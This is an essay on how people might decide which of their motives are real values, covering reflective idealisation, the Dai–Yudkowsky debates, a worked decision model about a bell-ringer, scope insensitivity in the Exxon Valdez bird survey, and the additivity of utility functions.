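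Ann's taste for simplicity starts at 1. Her weakest motive has a strength of 2, so she keeps all five. Ben's starts at 3. He drops his dislike of repetition, which raises his taste for simplicity to 5, so he drops the love of a challenge. At 7 he drops fairness, and at 9 he drops his friends. His taste for simplicity is now 11, which isn't enough to remove preventing suffering, which has a strength of 12, so he keeps that as his only value. Both have stopped, and neither wants to change anything in their remaining motives.

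Real reflection probably isn't this mechanical. One reader of Dai's thought that many values would survive it because people protect them. Someone who loves their family doesn't want to become a person who doesn't, and will be suspicious of any argument that leads there. Another reader replied that people protect plenty of false beliefs in the same way, and that this is no reason to keep them. The reply has some force if there is a truth about value for reflection to find, but the comparison with false beliefs is much weaker if there isn't. In either case, a motive that one person protects may be missing in another, so this resistance could make people's conclusions more stable without making them more alike.

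Experiments give us only limited evidence of this. A single argument swayed many of the people who faced the Allais choices, though they might have agreed with each other after reading both sides and thinking for a month. Agreement may also depend on the subject, since the 2026 reanalysis by Bayle and colleagues found good evidence that people treat circular preferences as mistakes, but none that they treat a love of certainty that way. Because these experiments involved choices about money over an hour or so, we can learn very little from them about what the same people would think of friendship after a century.

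Michael Smith has argued that if people have reasons to act at all, fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. Sobel argued against him in a 1999 paper. Some newer criticism would apply even if every informed adviser gave the same advice. Zhuang, for example, argues that Railton's account can't easily achieve all its aims, which include treating a person's good as a matter of natural fact, independent of anyone's opinion.

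Agreement wouldn't guarantee that a conclusion is right, either. In a later discussion of the nature of value, Dai distinguished the possibility that each person's reflection leads to one stable result from the possibility that there are right and wrong ways to turn confused motives into preferences. If there are wrong ways, a person could reach the same conclusion every time they reflected and still be wrong. Carlsmith has a similar worry about the view that a conclusion is true because inquiry ends there. On that view, if an inquiry drifted towards maximising the number of bricks and stayed there, maximising bricks would be right.

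In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed applying idealisation to the whole of humanity. He called the result coherent extrapolated volition, and meant it as a goal for a future artificial intelligence powerful enough to reshape the world. The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, and it would act on those wishes where they agreed. Dai doubts that they would agree enough. Yudkowsky relies heavily on the psychological similarity of human beings, but Dai thinks this gives people similar evolved motives without ensuring that they would endorse the same ones. People begin with different moral intuitions, and reflection seems to him to drive them apart more often than it brings them together. Like Ann and Ben, they might all still want to prevent suffering, which would give the system something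 to act on, but it would also have to decide what to do about wishes they didn't share, such as Ann's wish to keep her friendships.

Some people think it makes sense to act as if reflection converges. They argue that if it does, anyone who clings to their present opinions misses the answer, and if it doesn't, all the possible endpoints are equally good and nothing is lost. A reader of Carlsmith's objected that this works for people with few firm convictions, but someone who is already sure that they care about their friends could lose that by deferring to a procedure they barely understand. If other procedures would have led to different conclusions, that person has given up their friends for no good reason.

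The reader suggested that people use cautious forms of reflection, which are unlikely to change their firmest convictions, to work out the values they are unsure about. Someone might be certain that they want to help others but not know whether it is better to make existing people happier or to create more happy people. They could think about that question for years while treating the wish to help as fixed. Carlsmith thought this caution was reasonable, perhaps even for people who are very unsure what they value.

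## Deciding which way doubt should count

A woman has rung church bells every Tuesday for eleven years, and she can't tell whether she values it or just turns up out of habit. She is pleased when the others call off practice, but she was upset when the parish talked of closing the tower. She would refuse a pill that removed her interest in bells, but that is weak evidence because she would refuse most pills. Careful thought hasn't settled the question, and she still has to decide whether to go next Tuesday.

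### A reason to keep or a reason to create

In the 2011 discussion of whether human values are simple, Dai began by talking about keeping and discarding values, as everyone else did, but then decided that these were the wrong words. He thought that people start with intuitions and have to make preferences out of them, so they need a reason to turn a motive into a preference, not just the lack of a reason to discard it. Most of his opponents assumed instead that people should keep a motive unless they have a reason to reject it. One said that if he had to construct a reflective equilibrium, he would keep it as close as possible to the apparent values he already endorsed.

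The bell-ringer can apply both views by asking herself whether she would take up ringing now if she had never done it, and whether she has any reason to stop. If she answers no to both, she should give up the bells under Dai's default but carry on under his opponents'.

Dai applied his own default to his sympathy for other conscious humans and to his wish that no outside agent should "optimize" him too hard. After thinking about either for long enough, he became unsure why he might want to keep it. This is only weak evidence that they aren't basic values, because people usually can't give a further reason for the things they care about most. Suppose he starts with even odds that sympathy is one of his basic values. If it is, there may be a 90 per cent chance that he will find no deeper reason for it. If it's only a habit, he is certain to find none. Finding none then lowers the probability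 that sympathy is a basic value from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 47 per cent.

Neither default works for every motive at once. Someone who demanded a reason for all their motives together could never create a first preference, because a reason to create one has to appeal to something they already care about. Someone who kept every motive until they found an objection to it would keep habits too trivial to object to, such as always starting the stairs with the left foot.

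### Whether simple values are improbable

One of Dai's opponents thought that, before looking at any particular motive, people should expect their values to be complex. He reasoned that few of the values an agent could have are simple, and that an agent with simple values would need a clean design in which a simple goal controlled its behavior. But human beings have accidental complexity "in every joint". He thought expecting a brain full of detail to amount to a simple goal was like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and arrange itself on a grid.

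The counting argument behind this is sound. Something picked at random from all the possibilities is almost certain to be complex, like the record of a million coin tosses.

Dai answered with the examples of Tourette's and gambling, which show that some of the detail in a brain has no bearing on what its owner values. His opponent still needed to argue that much of the detail matters, even for people who would discard it on reflection. The opponent replied that he was only saying where to start. He argued that brains are probably relevant because decisions happen there, and that simplicity is a rare property that needs strong evidence. He saw no more reason to consider simplicity than to consider whether the future should contain a perfect replica of himself from 1995.

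That reply works against anyone who picks one simple goal and claims that everybody has it. It doesn't answer Dai, because a person's values come from some process of selection, which may favour simplicity, and not from a random draw of all possible values. Another commenter asked why simplicity should count as rare, given how much of mathematics is simple. Even the air in a room has a simple description if we want only its temperature and pressure. Nobody had shown whether a person's values can be described that simply or need as much detail as the position of every molecule.

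Dai therefore has a slightly stronger case in this exchange. Two examples of irrelevant detail don't show that most of the detail is irrelevant, and he never claimed they did.

His opponent then made a better point. Even if people's values are simple, someone who doesn't know which simple values they have must act under complicated uncertainty. Dai replied that the possibility of simple values still affects long-term plans. They were thinking about what goals to give a powerful AI, and if the right answer might be simple, people might discover it within a few decades and write it down directly. For the bell-ringer, though, the opponent seems right. The company may be all she values about Tuesdays, but she can't safely swap the bells for the pub until she knows that.

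A taste for simplicity could also affect the decision, as it did when Ben dropped his friends. One commenter doubted that people would keep this taste once they realised that the usual arguments for simple explanations apply to facts and not to values. Carlsmith gives this some support when he describes ethicists as fitting a curve to their intuitions, with some accepting a worse fit for the sake of more elegant principles. This treats intuitions as imperfect evidence of true principles, which makes sense for a realist. People who think their values depend on their own attitudes have no such principles to find. They may still like simplicity, but then it is one more motive, and by Dai's default they need a reason to turn it into a preference.

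### Motives that defend themselves

Dai's readers also disagreed about whether love of family would survive reflection because people protect it. The commenter who raised this possibility took the same view of the desire for varied experiences. He added that neither seemed much more arbitrary than a version of hedonism precise enough to specify what counts as a pleasure and whether to add pleasures up or average them, so he expected either all three to survive or none.

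This is a good argument against discarding only some motives as arbitrary. If Ben drops his friends because caring about those particular people is arbitrary, he has to explain why adding pleasures up instead of averaging them isn't equally arbitrary. But he could agree that both are arbitrary and give up both.

The reader who compared protected motives to protected false beliefs weakened the comparison by conceding that values are raw data for reflection as well as theories we might reject on reflection. A man's stubborn attachment to his brother is some evidence of what he cares about, whereas his stubborn belief that the Moon is hollow is no evidence about the Moon. The attachment's stubbornness isn't conclusive, because cravings can be stubborn too, and the procrastinator who avoided every cure in case it worked was also protecting a motive.

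*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* says that people stop reflecting when they no longer feel any urge to change their moral views. At that point "the morality judges itself", and a mistake in how they began can make them stop in the wrong place. A motive that resists revision will probably still be there when they stop, whether or not it deserves to be. We should therefore accept the commenter's prediction that such motives will last, but treat their lasting as only weak evidence that they are genuine values.

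### The calculation

The bell-ringer may make one of two mistakes. If ringing is a value and she drops it, she suffers a loss, L. If it is only a habit and she keeps it, she pays a cost, C, in cold Tuesday evenings. Let p be the probability that it is a value. Dropping it has an expected cost of pL, and keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so she should keep it when

pL > (1 − p)C.

Suppose she thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that ringing is a value, but that losing it would be ten times as bad as wasting the evenings. With p = 0.2, L = 10 and C = 1, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 if she stops ringing and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if she continues. She should keep ringing, even though she thinks it's probably a habit.

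The formula implies that she should keep any motive whose probability of being a value is greater than C ÷ (L + C), which here is 1 in 11. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be one half. Much of the dispute about the burden of proof may be a disagreement about this ratio. Someone who thinks losing a value is far worse than keeping a habit will want reasons for dropping a motive, while someone who thinks habits crowd out what matters will want reasons for keeping one.

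Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* suggests that L can be very large. As *Rationality Reading Group* summarises it, a future missing just one of the things people value could turn out dull or empty. But we have to justify a large L separately for each motive. If we set L at 1,000 for everything, the threshold drops to 1 in 1,001, and we would have to keep nearly every twitch. That would be much like paying the stranger $5 because the threatened harm is so big.

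The figures so far assume that the bell-ringer's decision is final. Suppose instead that L and C cover ten years, and that she stops for one year as a trial. If ringing is a value, there is a 90 per cent chance that she'll notice and go back, having lost one year's worth, or 1, and a 10 per cent chance that she'll never notice and will lose the full 10. L is now 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, so the expected loss from stopping is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38. That is less than the expected loss of 0.8 from carrying on, so she should try a year off.

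The answer depends heavily on whether she would notice if dropping the motive was a mistake. With these numbers, the trial is worth it only if the chance that she would notice is above two thirds. She'd probably notice with bells, since she will still hear them on Sundays. But someone who experiments with caring less about their friends may not miss them after a year, because they have come to care less. If the chance of noticing is only 20 per cent, L is 8.2, and the expected loss from dropping the motive is 1.64. Pressing a button that removed the motive would be riskier still than not acting on it for a while, since the person would no longer have the motive that could make them miss what they had given up.

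She could also ring less often. A later commenter on Dai's question thought reflection is better at ranking motives than at getting rid of them. He approved of reading funny websites, but less than he approved of writing his novel. After a good day's writing he no longer minded the websites, and he thought deleting the desire would be a pity because he might one day find time for both. If the bell-ringer goes every other week, she might lose only 2 of the 10 and bear only 0.3 of the burden, since she can skip the coldest evenings. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64, which is better than going every week. Compromising would never beat the better of the two extremes if half the practices gave her exactly half the benefit for half the burden.

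### Whose loss it is

It's harder to say where the 10 came from. The bell-ringer could ask how bad the loss seems to her now, but her present feelings are what she was trying to assess. A smoker asked on a bad morning might say giving up cigarettes would be a loss of 50. The bell-ringer could instead ask how the loss would seem after she had stopped. If she has lost interest in bells by then, she'll say she lost nothing. And if she keeps a pointless habit for another ten years, she may grow so fond of it that she sees no harm in having kept it. Either way, she will probably think she chose correctly.

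An ideally informed version of her could give her a figure, but Carlsmith's doubts about choosing one such version apply here too. Dai's view makes the problem worse, because if she has no preference until she creates one, it's unclear what she loses by not creating it.

A partial solution may be to measure some of the loss by the values she isn't in doubt about. She is certain that she cares about her friends, and four of them ring. She also knows that she sleeps badly without exercise. Together, these losses might add up to 4. She would lose that much by stopping even if ringing turned out to be only a habit, so it belongs on both sides of the calculation, as a loss that doesn't depend on p. That is enough to settle her case, but not the case of someone deciding whether to keep sympathy itself, because most of the values they might use to measure the loss depend on sympathy.

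She can also see how much the disputed figure matters. If p = 0.2 and C = 1, and she leaves out her friends and her sleep, keeping is the better choice whenever L is above 4. If L is above 4 on every view she takes seriously, she doesn't need to choose between those views.

### Keeping what is already there

Her two questions, whether she would take up ringing now and whether she has a reason to stop, can have different answers because she already rings. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping existing things of value, even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. He thought that we may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. He also thought that we should accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything to suit ourselves. The bias isn't absolute, as a review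 of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* points out, so a big enough improvement can outweigh it.

Cohen gives the example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make way for a slightly better one. He says this person has treated the statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value".

If Cohen is right, we can't always subtract the value of a replacement from the loss. Suppose the bell-ringer could join a choir that would give her 9 of the 10 she might lose. L falls to 1, the expected loss from dropping the bells is 0.2, and she should join the choir. Someone who agrees with Cohen might add 5 because the bells are already part of her life. L is then 6, the expected loss is 1.2, and she should keep ringing. She can't work out from his argument whether to add 5 or 1.

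His argument also can't raise p, because Cohen's principle, as Nebel (2021) states it in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, covers existing things that are valuable for more than their usefulness, and she doesn't know whether ringing is valuable to her. Nebel adds that the principle seems to preserve too much, since we have no reason to make a sandcastle last forever and would gladly swap a pleasant sensation for a slightly better one. The principle also gives no reason to restore things. If someone had replaced the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* with a good forgery, the principle would protect the forgery. It would likewise protect a person's current interests, even if they had carelessly dropped better ones to make room for these.

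In Samuel Scheffler's version, we have reason to preserve things that we value and that are worth valuing. Nebel thinks this may deal with the sandcastle case, since we value a sandcastle partly because it won't last. It is no more help to the bell-ringer, who would already have to know that she values ringing. Nebel's own version protects those for whom things can go well or badly, which would include the bell-ringer's fellow ringers but not her motive.

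People may resist a change only because it is a change. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests, and American consumers were furious. Nebel opens an earlier paper with this example and argues that a bias towards the status quo is sometimes fully rational, and that theories which judge preferences only by the person's own attitudes can't plausibly condemn it.

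In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this bias called the reversal test. Someone who thinks it would be bad to have less of something considers whether it would also be bad to have more. If so, they should be able to explain why the present amount is about right. The bell-ringer doesn't want to give up Tuesdays or add Thursdays. She might say that one evening a week is enough to keep her in practice and still leaves time for her family, which is a good explanation. If her only reason is that she has always rung on Tuesdays, she should probably take the year off.

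## Turning an intuition into a utility function

Suppose the bell-ringer takes her year off, misses the bells and goes back, now fairly sure that she values ringing. To weigh it against her other values, she has to put numbers on it, and she doesn't know whether two evenings a week would be worth twice as much to her as one. Doubling the amount of something good may double its value to a person, increase it slightly or not increase it at all, and they can't work out which from a strong feeling that it matters.

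### A hundred viewings and a hundred strangers

In 2009 Dai asked his readers how much they would pay to see a typical film once or a hundred times, and how much to save the life of one random stranger or a hundred. In both cases, most people would pay far less than a hundred times as much for a hundred as for one. We call the first pattern boredom, and psychologists call the second scope insensitivity, which means valuing a good almost the same regardless of the amount. Yudkowsky had treated boredom as a gift from evolution that people should treasure, and scope insensitivity as an obvious error they should correct. Dai wanted to know what justified the difference.

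He distinguished how our feelings scale from how our choices scale. A second viewing doesn't give twice the pleasure of one, and saving two lives doesn't feel twice as good as saving one. We also don't act as if two viewings or two lives were worth twice as much as one. But a person can have either pattern without the other. A paramedic may feel no more pleased after pulling two people from a wreck than after pulling one, and still drive first to the crash with two casualties.

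Yudkowsky's slogan "shut up and multiply" is advice to value lives directly and in proportion to their number when making choices, even if one's feelings hardly change as the number grows. Nobody gives this advice about films, since it would be absurd to watch a film a hundred times as though one weren't bored.

Yudkowsky sometimes described scope insensitivity as an arithmetic mistake, as if the brain had tried to multiply by eight and failed. Dai doubted this, because people multiply by eight easily in other contexts, and scope insensitivity starts with numbers as low as two. A reader replied that exact arithmetic is a late invention, and that the parts of the brain that produce emotions may not be able to do it. Dai answered that he wasn't claiming those parts could multiply, only that they weren't trying to. People already want to correct their arithmetic mistakes, but if our feelings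 never tracked numbers, we need some other reason to want our choices to track them.

Another reader thought the comparison was unfair, because Dai had compared a hundred showings of one film with saving a hundred different people. Plenty of people would pay for a hundred different films. A fairer comparison might be saving the same man a hundred times, and one reader admitted that he would eventually stop. This weakens the analogy but makes the answers about strangers more puzzling, since repetition can't explain them.

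### Birds in the oil ponds

The best-known evidence of scope insensitivity comes from a survey about birds. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected the authorities to calculate part of the damages by contingent valuation, which uses surveys to estimate the value people place on things simply because they exist (Congressional Research Service, *Natural Resources*). The company paid a team of economists to test the method, and Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) reported the results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*.

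At two malls in the Atlanta area, 1,205 shoppers completed the bird questionnaire. They read that migrating waterfowl were dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and that new regulations could make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting. Different groups read that about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died this way each year. Each shopper then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, for the covers.

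The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That comes to 4 cents a bird in the first group, 0.39 cents in the second and 0.044 cents in the third. The median answer was $25 in all three groups.

These averages leave out 29 per cent of the shoppers, mostly because they gave no figure or answered zero in protest (some thought the oil companies should pay). Desvousges and colleagues also calculated averages that adjusted for factors such as age and whether people hunted waterfowl. The best-fitting version gave $59, $59 and $71, with no statistically significant differences. Another version gave $81, $80 and $123, with weak evidence of a difference. So the number of birds may have had some effect, but it was nowhere near a hundredfold.

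In a companion survey, people offered $144 on average to limit the damage from small oil spills but only $95 to limit the damage from all oil spills, although the larger programme included everything in the smaller one.

Exxon stood to gain if the method failed, so the design deserves scrutiny, though the researchers say the company put no pressure on them. The questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1 percent" of the 8.5 million in the flyway, 20,000 as "less than 1 percent" and 200,000 as "about 2 percent". Shoppers who went by the percentages would have seen little difference between the first two. The researchers had also noticed in early discussion groups that people tended to guess what a programme would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them, so they added a line in bold to discourage this. If some shoppers still guessed the cost, it makes sense that their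 answers didn't rise with the number of birds, because the netting costs the same however many birds it saves.

Each shopper also saw only one number. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, wrote in a foreword to the 2010 edition that this is harder for people than choosing in a market, where they normally see the alternatives side by side. He reported that it was still difficult to establish whether answers in such surveys depend on quantity. People seem to respond more to quantity in choice experiments, which show them several amounts and let them pick, but they may also exaggerate more about what they would pay.

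Other studies suggest that the birds are an extreme case. According to *Scope Insensitivity*, an essay by Yudkowsky, residents of four western American states would pay 28 per cent more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one. In a study of drinking water, people would pay $3.78 to remove a risk of death and $15.23 to remove a risk about 600 times greater.

Another article called *Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) describes responses like these with the formula R = X × Nᵇ. R is how much people give, X is what they would give for one victim, N is the number of victims, and b measures how much N affects R. A hundred times as many victims get a hundred times as much if b is 1, but only ten times as much if b is one half. The answers about drinking water imply that b is about 0.22. The answers about birds imply that it is about 0.02, so the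 number of birds hardly affected them.

### Three functions

The formula describes the shoppers' answers, but we can't tell from it what they cared about. To find that out, we can write down what a person might care about and work out what they ought to pay if they did. Let's say saving 2,000 birds is worth $80 to them.

A person might value every bird saved equally. They might instead care about how many birds exist, but care less about each extra bird the more there already are. Their utility function would then be concave, and the logarithm is a standard example. Or they might want the satisfaction of having helped, which is the same however many birds they save.

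| What the person values | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bird saved, equally | $80 | $800 | $8,000 |
| The logarithm of all birds alive (a billion) | $80 | $800 | $7,999 |
| Having helped | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Average answers in the survey | $80 | $78 | $88 |

The logarithm comes nowhere near explaining the flat answers, though many people expect it to. If there are a billion birds, saving 2,000 raises the natural logarithm of their number by about 0.000002, and saving 200,000 raises it by about 0.0002, a hundred times as much. This is because a concave curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and 200,000 is a very small part of a billion. One of Dai's readers objected that such curves flatten out at high numbers, so extra lives add hardly anything. Each life does add very little, but the last of the 200,000 adds almost exactly as much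 as the first. Even for someone who cares only about the 8.5 million birds in the flyway, saving 200,000 is worth about 99 times as much as saving 2,000.

Someone could use the logarithm of the number of birds they save themselves, ignoring all the others. This is an odd thing to care about, and it still gives about $128 for 200,000 birds.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay blamed people's budgets. He might pay $100 to save ten swans, but he couldn't pay $1,000,000 to save 100,000, and each extra thousand dollars would hurt more than the last. Limited budgets are a good reason not to expect an average of $8,000, but they don't explain why the average fell by $2 when the number of birds rose tenfold, since most people who offered $25 could presumably have found another $25.

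The same reader also thought in terms of a fair share. He would give $50 to save two million swans if that would be enough as long as others gave the same. Someone who reasons this way pays according to what the job costs, as with the netting.

Another reader suggested giving people a fixed sum that had to go to charity and asking how they'd spend it. Suppose we give a shopper $80 and offer her two sets of covers, one that will save 2,000 birds and one that will save 200,000. She would almost certainly choose the second. If so, she isn't indifferent to the number of birds, even if she would have offered $80 for either set had she seen it alone.

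The fixed satisfaction fits the averages best, and Yudkowsky's *Scope Insensitivity* describes two quite different hypotheses that might explain why. People may be buying moral satisfaction, spending just enough to feel that they have done their duty. Or they may picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel, which would be the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

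If the shopper was buying satisfaction, she paid a sensible price for it. If she was using the picture to judge how much good the covers would do, she misjudged it by her own standards. She could ask herself whether she would want her money back if she learned that the covers had never saved a bird. If so, she was paying for more than satisfaction.

### Deciding what the function is about

Boredom is much easier to express as a utility function. Suppose a woman would pay £10 to see a film, and each viewing gives her half as much enjoyment as the last. The second is worth £5 to her and the third £2.50. In general, n viewings are worth 20 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) pounds, so four are worth £18.75 and a hundred are worth almost £20. She should therefore pay about twice as much for a hundred viewings as for one. She has added up their value correctly, because the later viewings give her very little of what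 she wanted.

This curve has much the same shape as the shoppers' answers, but that doesn't justify using it for birds. The last bird rescued from the pond benefits as much as the first. The halving would apply only if what mattered were the rescuer's pleasure in each rescue, and most people who give money to save birds would deny that this is what matters.

So before choosing a curve, a person has to decide what the function ranges over, such as the state of the world, their own experience, or their own actions. The shopper may have a motive of each kind. She might want fewer birds to drown, enjoy feeling helpful, and want to be someone who contributes. The first motive should grow almost in proportion to the number of birds, while the other two may hardly grow at all. If she writes a single function for "caring about birds", she'll mix them up.

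Dai's main challenge was to find a reason for valuing lives in proportion to their number that wouldn't apply equally well to films. He is right that feeling good when we think about saving strangers is a poor reason to conclude that their lives are valuable. We also feel good watching a well-made film, and we don't think that watching it has any value apart from that feeling.

One of Dai's readers gave a better reason, saying he wanted to save people because they didn't want to die. He wasn't moved much by a film crowd cheering the hero, but he couldn't forget a scene in which a sick girl screamed that she was afraid of dying, and then died. His concern is for the girl, not for his own feelings. Dai accepted that some people claim to value lives apart from their own feelings, but pointed out that others claim not to. If both groups are right about themselves, they need different utility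 functions.

The motives can also depend on each other. Another reader imagined Sally, who gives $100 a month to help stray dogs and feels like a good person. Someone points out that unless she thinks dogs matter more than people, she should give the money to help people. If she keeps giving to the dogs, she'll know she cares more about a warm feeling than about doing good, and the feeling will go away. So she switches charities and feels good again. Even if Sally gives only for the feeling, she gets it only when she believes she's giving for the results. A flat function for satisfaction would predict her donations badly.

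### Multiply, divide or toss a coin

Suppose a woman would pay $1 to rescue a duck she can see struggling in an oil pond, and $88 a year to save 200,000 ducks she can't see. If she wants to value ducks in proportion to their number, she has to change one of these figures.

Yudkowsky would tell her to multiply. If one duck is worth $1, 200,000 are worth $200,000, and she should give as much as she can reasonably afford. *Scope Insensitivity* tells would-be altruists to think with the part of the brain that handles the zeroes, not only the part that gets upset about one struggling bird.

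In 2010 Dai proposed the reverse, which he called "shut up and divide". He had noticed that his concern for humanity as a whole was limited, and decided that it made little sense to care much about random individuals he came across. By this method, the woman values each duck at 0.044 cents. At $20 an hour, that is less than a tenth of a second of her time, so she should walk past the pond.

Both methods make her figures proportional, so she can't use consistency to choose between them, just as Bob couldn't use it to decide which prison sentence to change. Dai asked why people should derive their values from their strong response to one person's suffering rather than from their equally human lack of response to the suffering of millions. He found it hard to justify favoring one over the other, and wondered whether we should keep our scope insensitivity, as we keep our boredom.

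A commenter on LessWrong later objected that we need explicit calculation only where our feelings stop responding to scale. Deciding how much to care about one bird isn't such a case, so we have no reason to let our weak response to a billion birds overrule our response to one. This seems a good objection, because the woman can see what is happening to the duck, but nobody can picture 200,000 of them. Her $88 therefore probably reflects the limits of her imagination more than her values.

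It isn't decisive, because responses to individuals also vary for reasons that people may not endorse. Dickert and colleagues report that people usually feel more sympathy for a single identified victim than for a group. In one study, compassion for children in need fell as soon as more than one child was in danger. The woman might have paid $5 if she had known the duck's name. If she is going to multiply, she should start with a response she would endorse, perhaps to an ordinary duck rather than the most pitiful one.

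The same comment warned against multiplying across different kinds of things. We can easily agree that saving more birds is better if everything else stays the same, but a man who gives up novels and friends to earn more for charity may find that he needed them to keep going. Dai also worried that people who removed their scope insensitivity completely might sacrifice everything else they valued for strangers who cared little about them. He expected that after careful reflection most of us would become more empathetic without valuing lives in full proportion to their number.

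The woman can count every duck equally when she chooses between two bird charities, and decide separately how much of her income should go to birds. That would correct the strangest feature of the survey answers without committing her to give away $200,000.

The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977, as Dickert and colleagues summarise him, that we can't meaningfully add the value of saving one life to the value of saving another. On his view, if we can save either one person or fifty others, we should toss a coin, so that everybody has the same chance. This has some force, since nobody experiences fifty deaths. But we would also toss a coin between one person and one other. If we still toss it when 49 more people are in danger on one side, the danger to them makes no difference to what we do, and most people find that very hard to accept.

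Taurek's view is also awkward to write as a utility function. Suppose saving the one and saving the fifty are each worth 10. The expected value of tossing a coin to decide is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, so the toss is no better than picking a side. More generally, the expected value of a toss can never be higher than the value of its better outcome. To rank the toss highest, we have to count the fact that everyone had a fair chance as part of the outcome. The utility function then depends on how we chose as well as who survived.

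### When values can be added

Multiplication is repeated addition, and addition isn't always allowed. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains when it is. It describes someone choosing between a small central flat at £800 a month and a larger suburban one at £600. They give the central flat +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, for a total of −2. The suburban flat gets −2, +3 and −1, for a total of 0, so it scores higher.

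Suppose they also add or subtract a point for the length of each flat's commute, and another for how late they can get up. The central flat now scores 0 and the suburban one −2, which reverses the result. But they have counted the location three times. People sorting their motives can easily make the same mistake, for example by listing "seeing my friends", "not being lonely" and "Tuesdays at the pub" as separate values.

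A utility function is additive if the value of a whole option is the sum of a value for each of its features:

U(size, location, cost) = V₁(size) + V₂(location) + V₃(cost).

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved when an additive utility function can represent a person's preferences. Leaving aside some technicalities, if the preferences are complete and never go round in a circle, and at least three features matter, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are strongly separable. This means that when two options share some features, the person's ranking of them doesn't depend on what the shared features are.

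Suppose a man prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 when both cost £500 in rent, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. His preferences aren't strongly separable, which means that adding up separate scores for location, size and rent can't reproduce them. Equal rents add the same amount to both flats' totals, so changing the rent equally can't change which total is higher.

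Concern for other people can also violate separability. Suppose a woman wants herself and her three friends to be equally happy. If she and two of the friends have a happiness level of 2, she would rather the third friend were at 2 than at 8, but if they are at 8, she would rather the third were at 8 too. The value she places on one friend's happiness depends on how happy the rest are, so she can't find the total value by adding up a separate amount for each person.

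Schwarz suggests using separability to test whether we have identified a person's basic desires. If somebody's preferences over a list of features aren't separable, the list probably leaves out something they care about, or describes it badly. The woman's list might need an entry for equality. Anyone trying to write down their values can use this check, though it assumes that basic desires don't depend on one another, which some people may doubt.

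Whether boredom passes the test depends on what we list. If we list films, a person's choice for Tuesday depends on what they saw on Monday, so we can't give each film a fixed value and add up the values. If we list amounts of enjoyment, we can add them, because boredom has already reduced Tuesday's figure from 10 to 5. Described this way, boredom is only a fact about how much enjoyment a person gets, not a value.

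### Rules that agree until the numbers are large

Two utility functions can rank the options identically in every choice a person has ever faced and still rank them very differently in other choices. For example, one rescue plan might save 400 people for certain, while another has an even chance of saving 800 or 100. The second saves 450 on average, so someone who values every life equally prefers it. Someone who values the logarithm of the world's population also prefers it, because a few hundred lives are such a small fraction of the population that the logarithm is nearly linear over that range.

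If the numbers are ten million times larger, one policy will leave 4 billion people alive for certain, and another has an even chance of leaving 8 billion or 1 billion. The person who counts lives equally still takes the gamble, because it leaves 4.5 billion alive on average. The person whose utility is logarithmic chooses the safe policy, because to them the gamble is only as good as having 2.8 billion people alive for certain. Neither could have learned which function they had from a lifetime of ordinary decisions.

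Dickert and colleagues describe another pair of rules that diverge in the same way. Under the first, each life counts equally however many are at risk. Under the second, lives count equally until the losses threaten the survival of a whole group, and then each further life counts for more. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and the value rises with an exponent of 1.5 beyond it, with no jump at the threshold. Both rules value 500 lives at 500, but the first values 4,000 lives at 4,000 and the second values them at 8,000. The difference could decide whether to save the last speakers of a language or a slightly larger number of people from a big city.

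Ordinary cases don't support the simplest rule over its rivals, and they are the only cases in which most of us have much experience. We can consult our intuitions about billions of people, but our feelings stop responding to numbers that large. It seems better for a person to keep several utility functions and notice when they disagree. If a decision depends on which one they use, they have found something they don't yet know about their values.

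### Is variety worth having for its own sake?

Boredom also makes it hard to tell what we value. Someone who cares only about enjoyment and someone who also cares about variety will both avoid seeing a film a hundred times. Their choices would differ if they could switch boredom off. If every viewing were then worth 10 units of enjoyment, a hundred viewings would be worth 1,000, and the person who cares only about enjoyment should find the best film ever made and never watch anything else.

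Yudkowsky thinks leaving out boredom would be a disaster. He imagines that a mind with almost every human value except boredom would spend the rest of time replaying a single perfect experience. The mind would enjoy each repetition as much as the first, so his objection can't be that it lacks enjoyment. He concludes that our dislike of repetition is an extremely important value.

Dai's doubts began with boredoms that people regret. A music lover may be sorry that his favourite piece no longer moves him, and a wife may wish she still loved her husband as deeply as she used to. They might well remove these boredoms if they could. In 2009 Dai expected people, on reflection, to reduce some of their boredoms and keep the rest, but he also warned that removing only some might leave us endlessly doing the one thing that no longer bored us. By 2011, when he attributed his dislike of an easy future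 to signalling, he thought he might discard boredom altogether.

Yudkowsky's example is powerful, but it removes much more than variety. A mind that replays one experience forever never makes another friend, learns anything or helps anyone. Someone horrified by it may be reacting to the loss of those things. They may also be imagining how bored they would be, though the example rules out boredom.

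A milder case separates these possibilities better. A woman has close friends, interesting work and a new language to learn, and she listens to the same string quartet every evening with as much delight as the first time. If we see nothing to regret in her evenings, we probably value friendship and learning more than variety, and can give those their own terms in the utility function without adding one for boredom. If we still think she is missing something, even though she wouldn't enjoy other music more, we have better evidence that we value variety for its own sake. We can then ask how much of her delight we would give up to have her hear something else.

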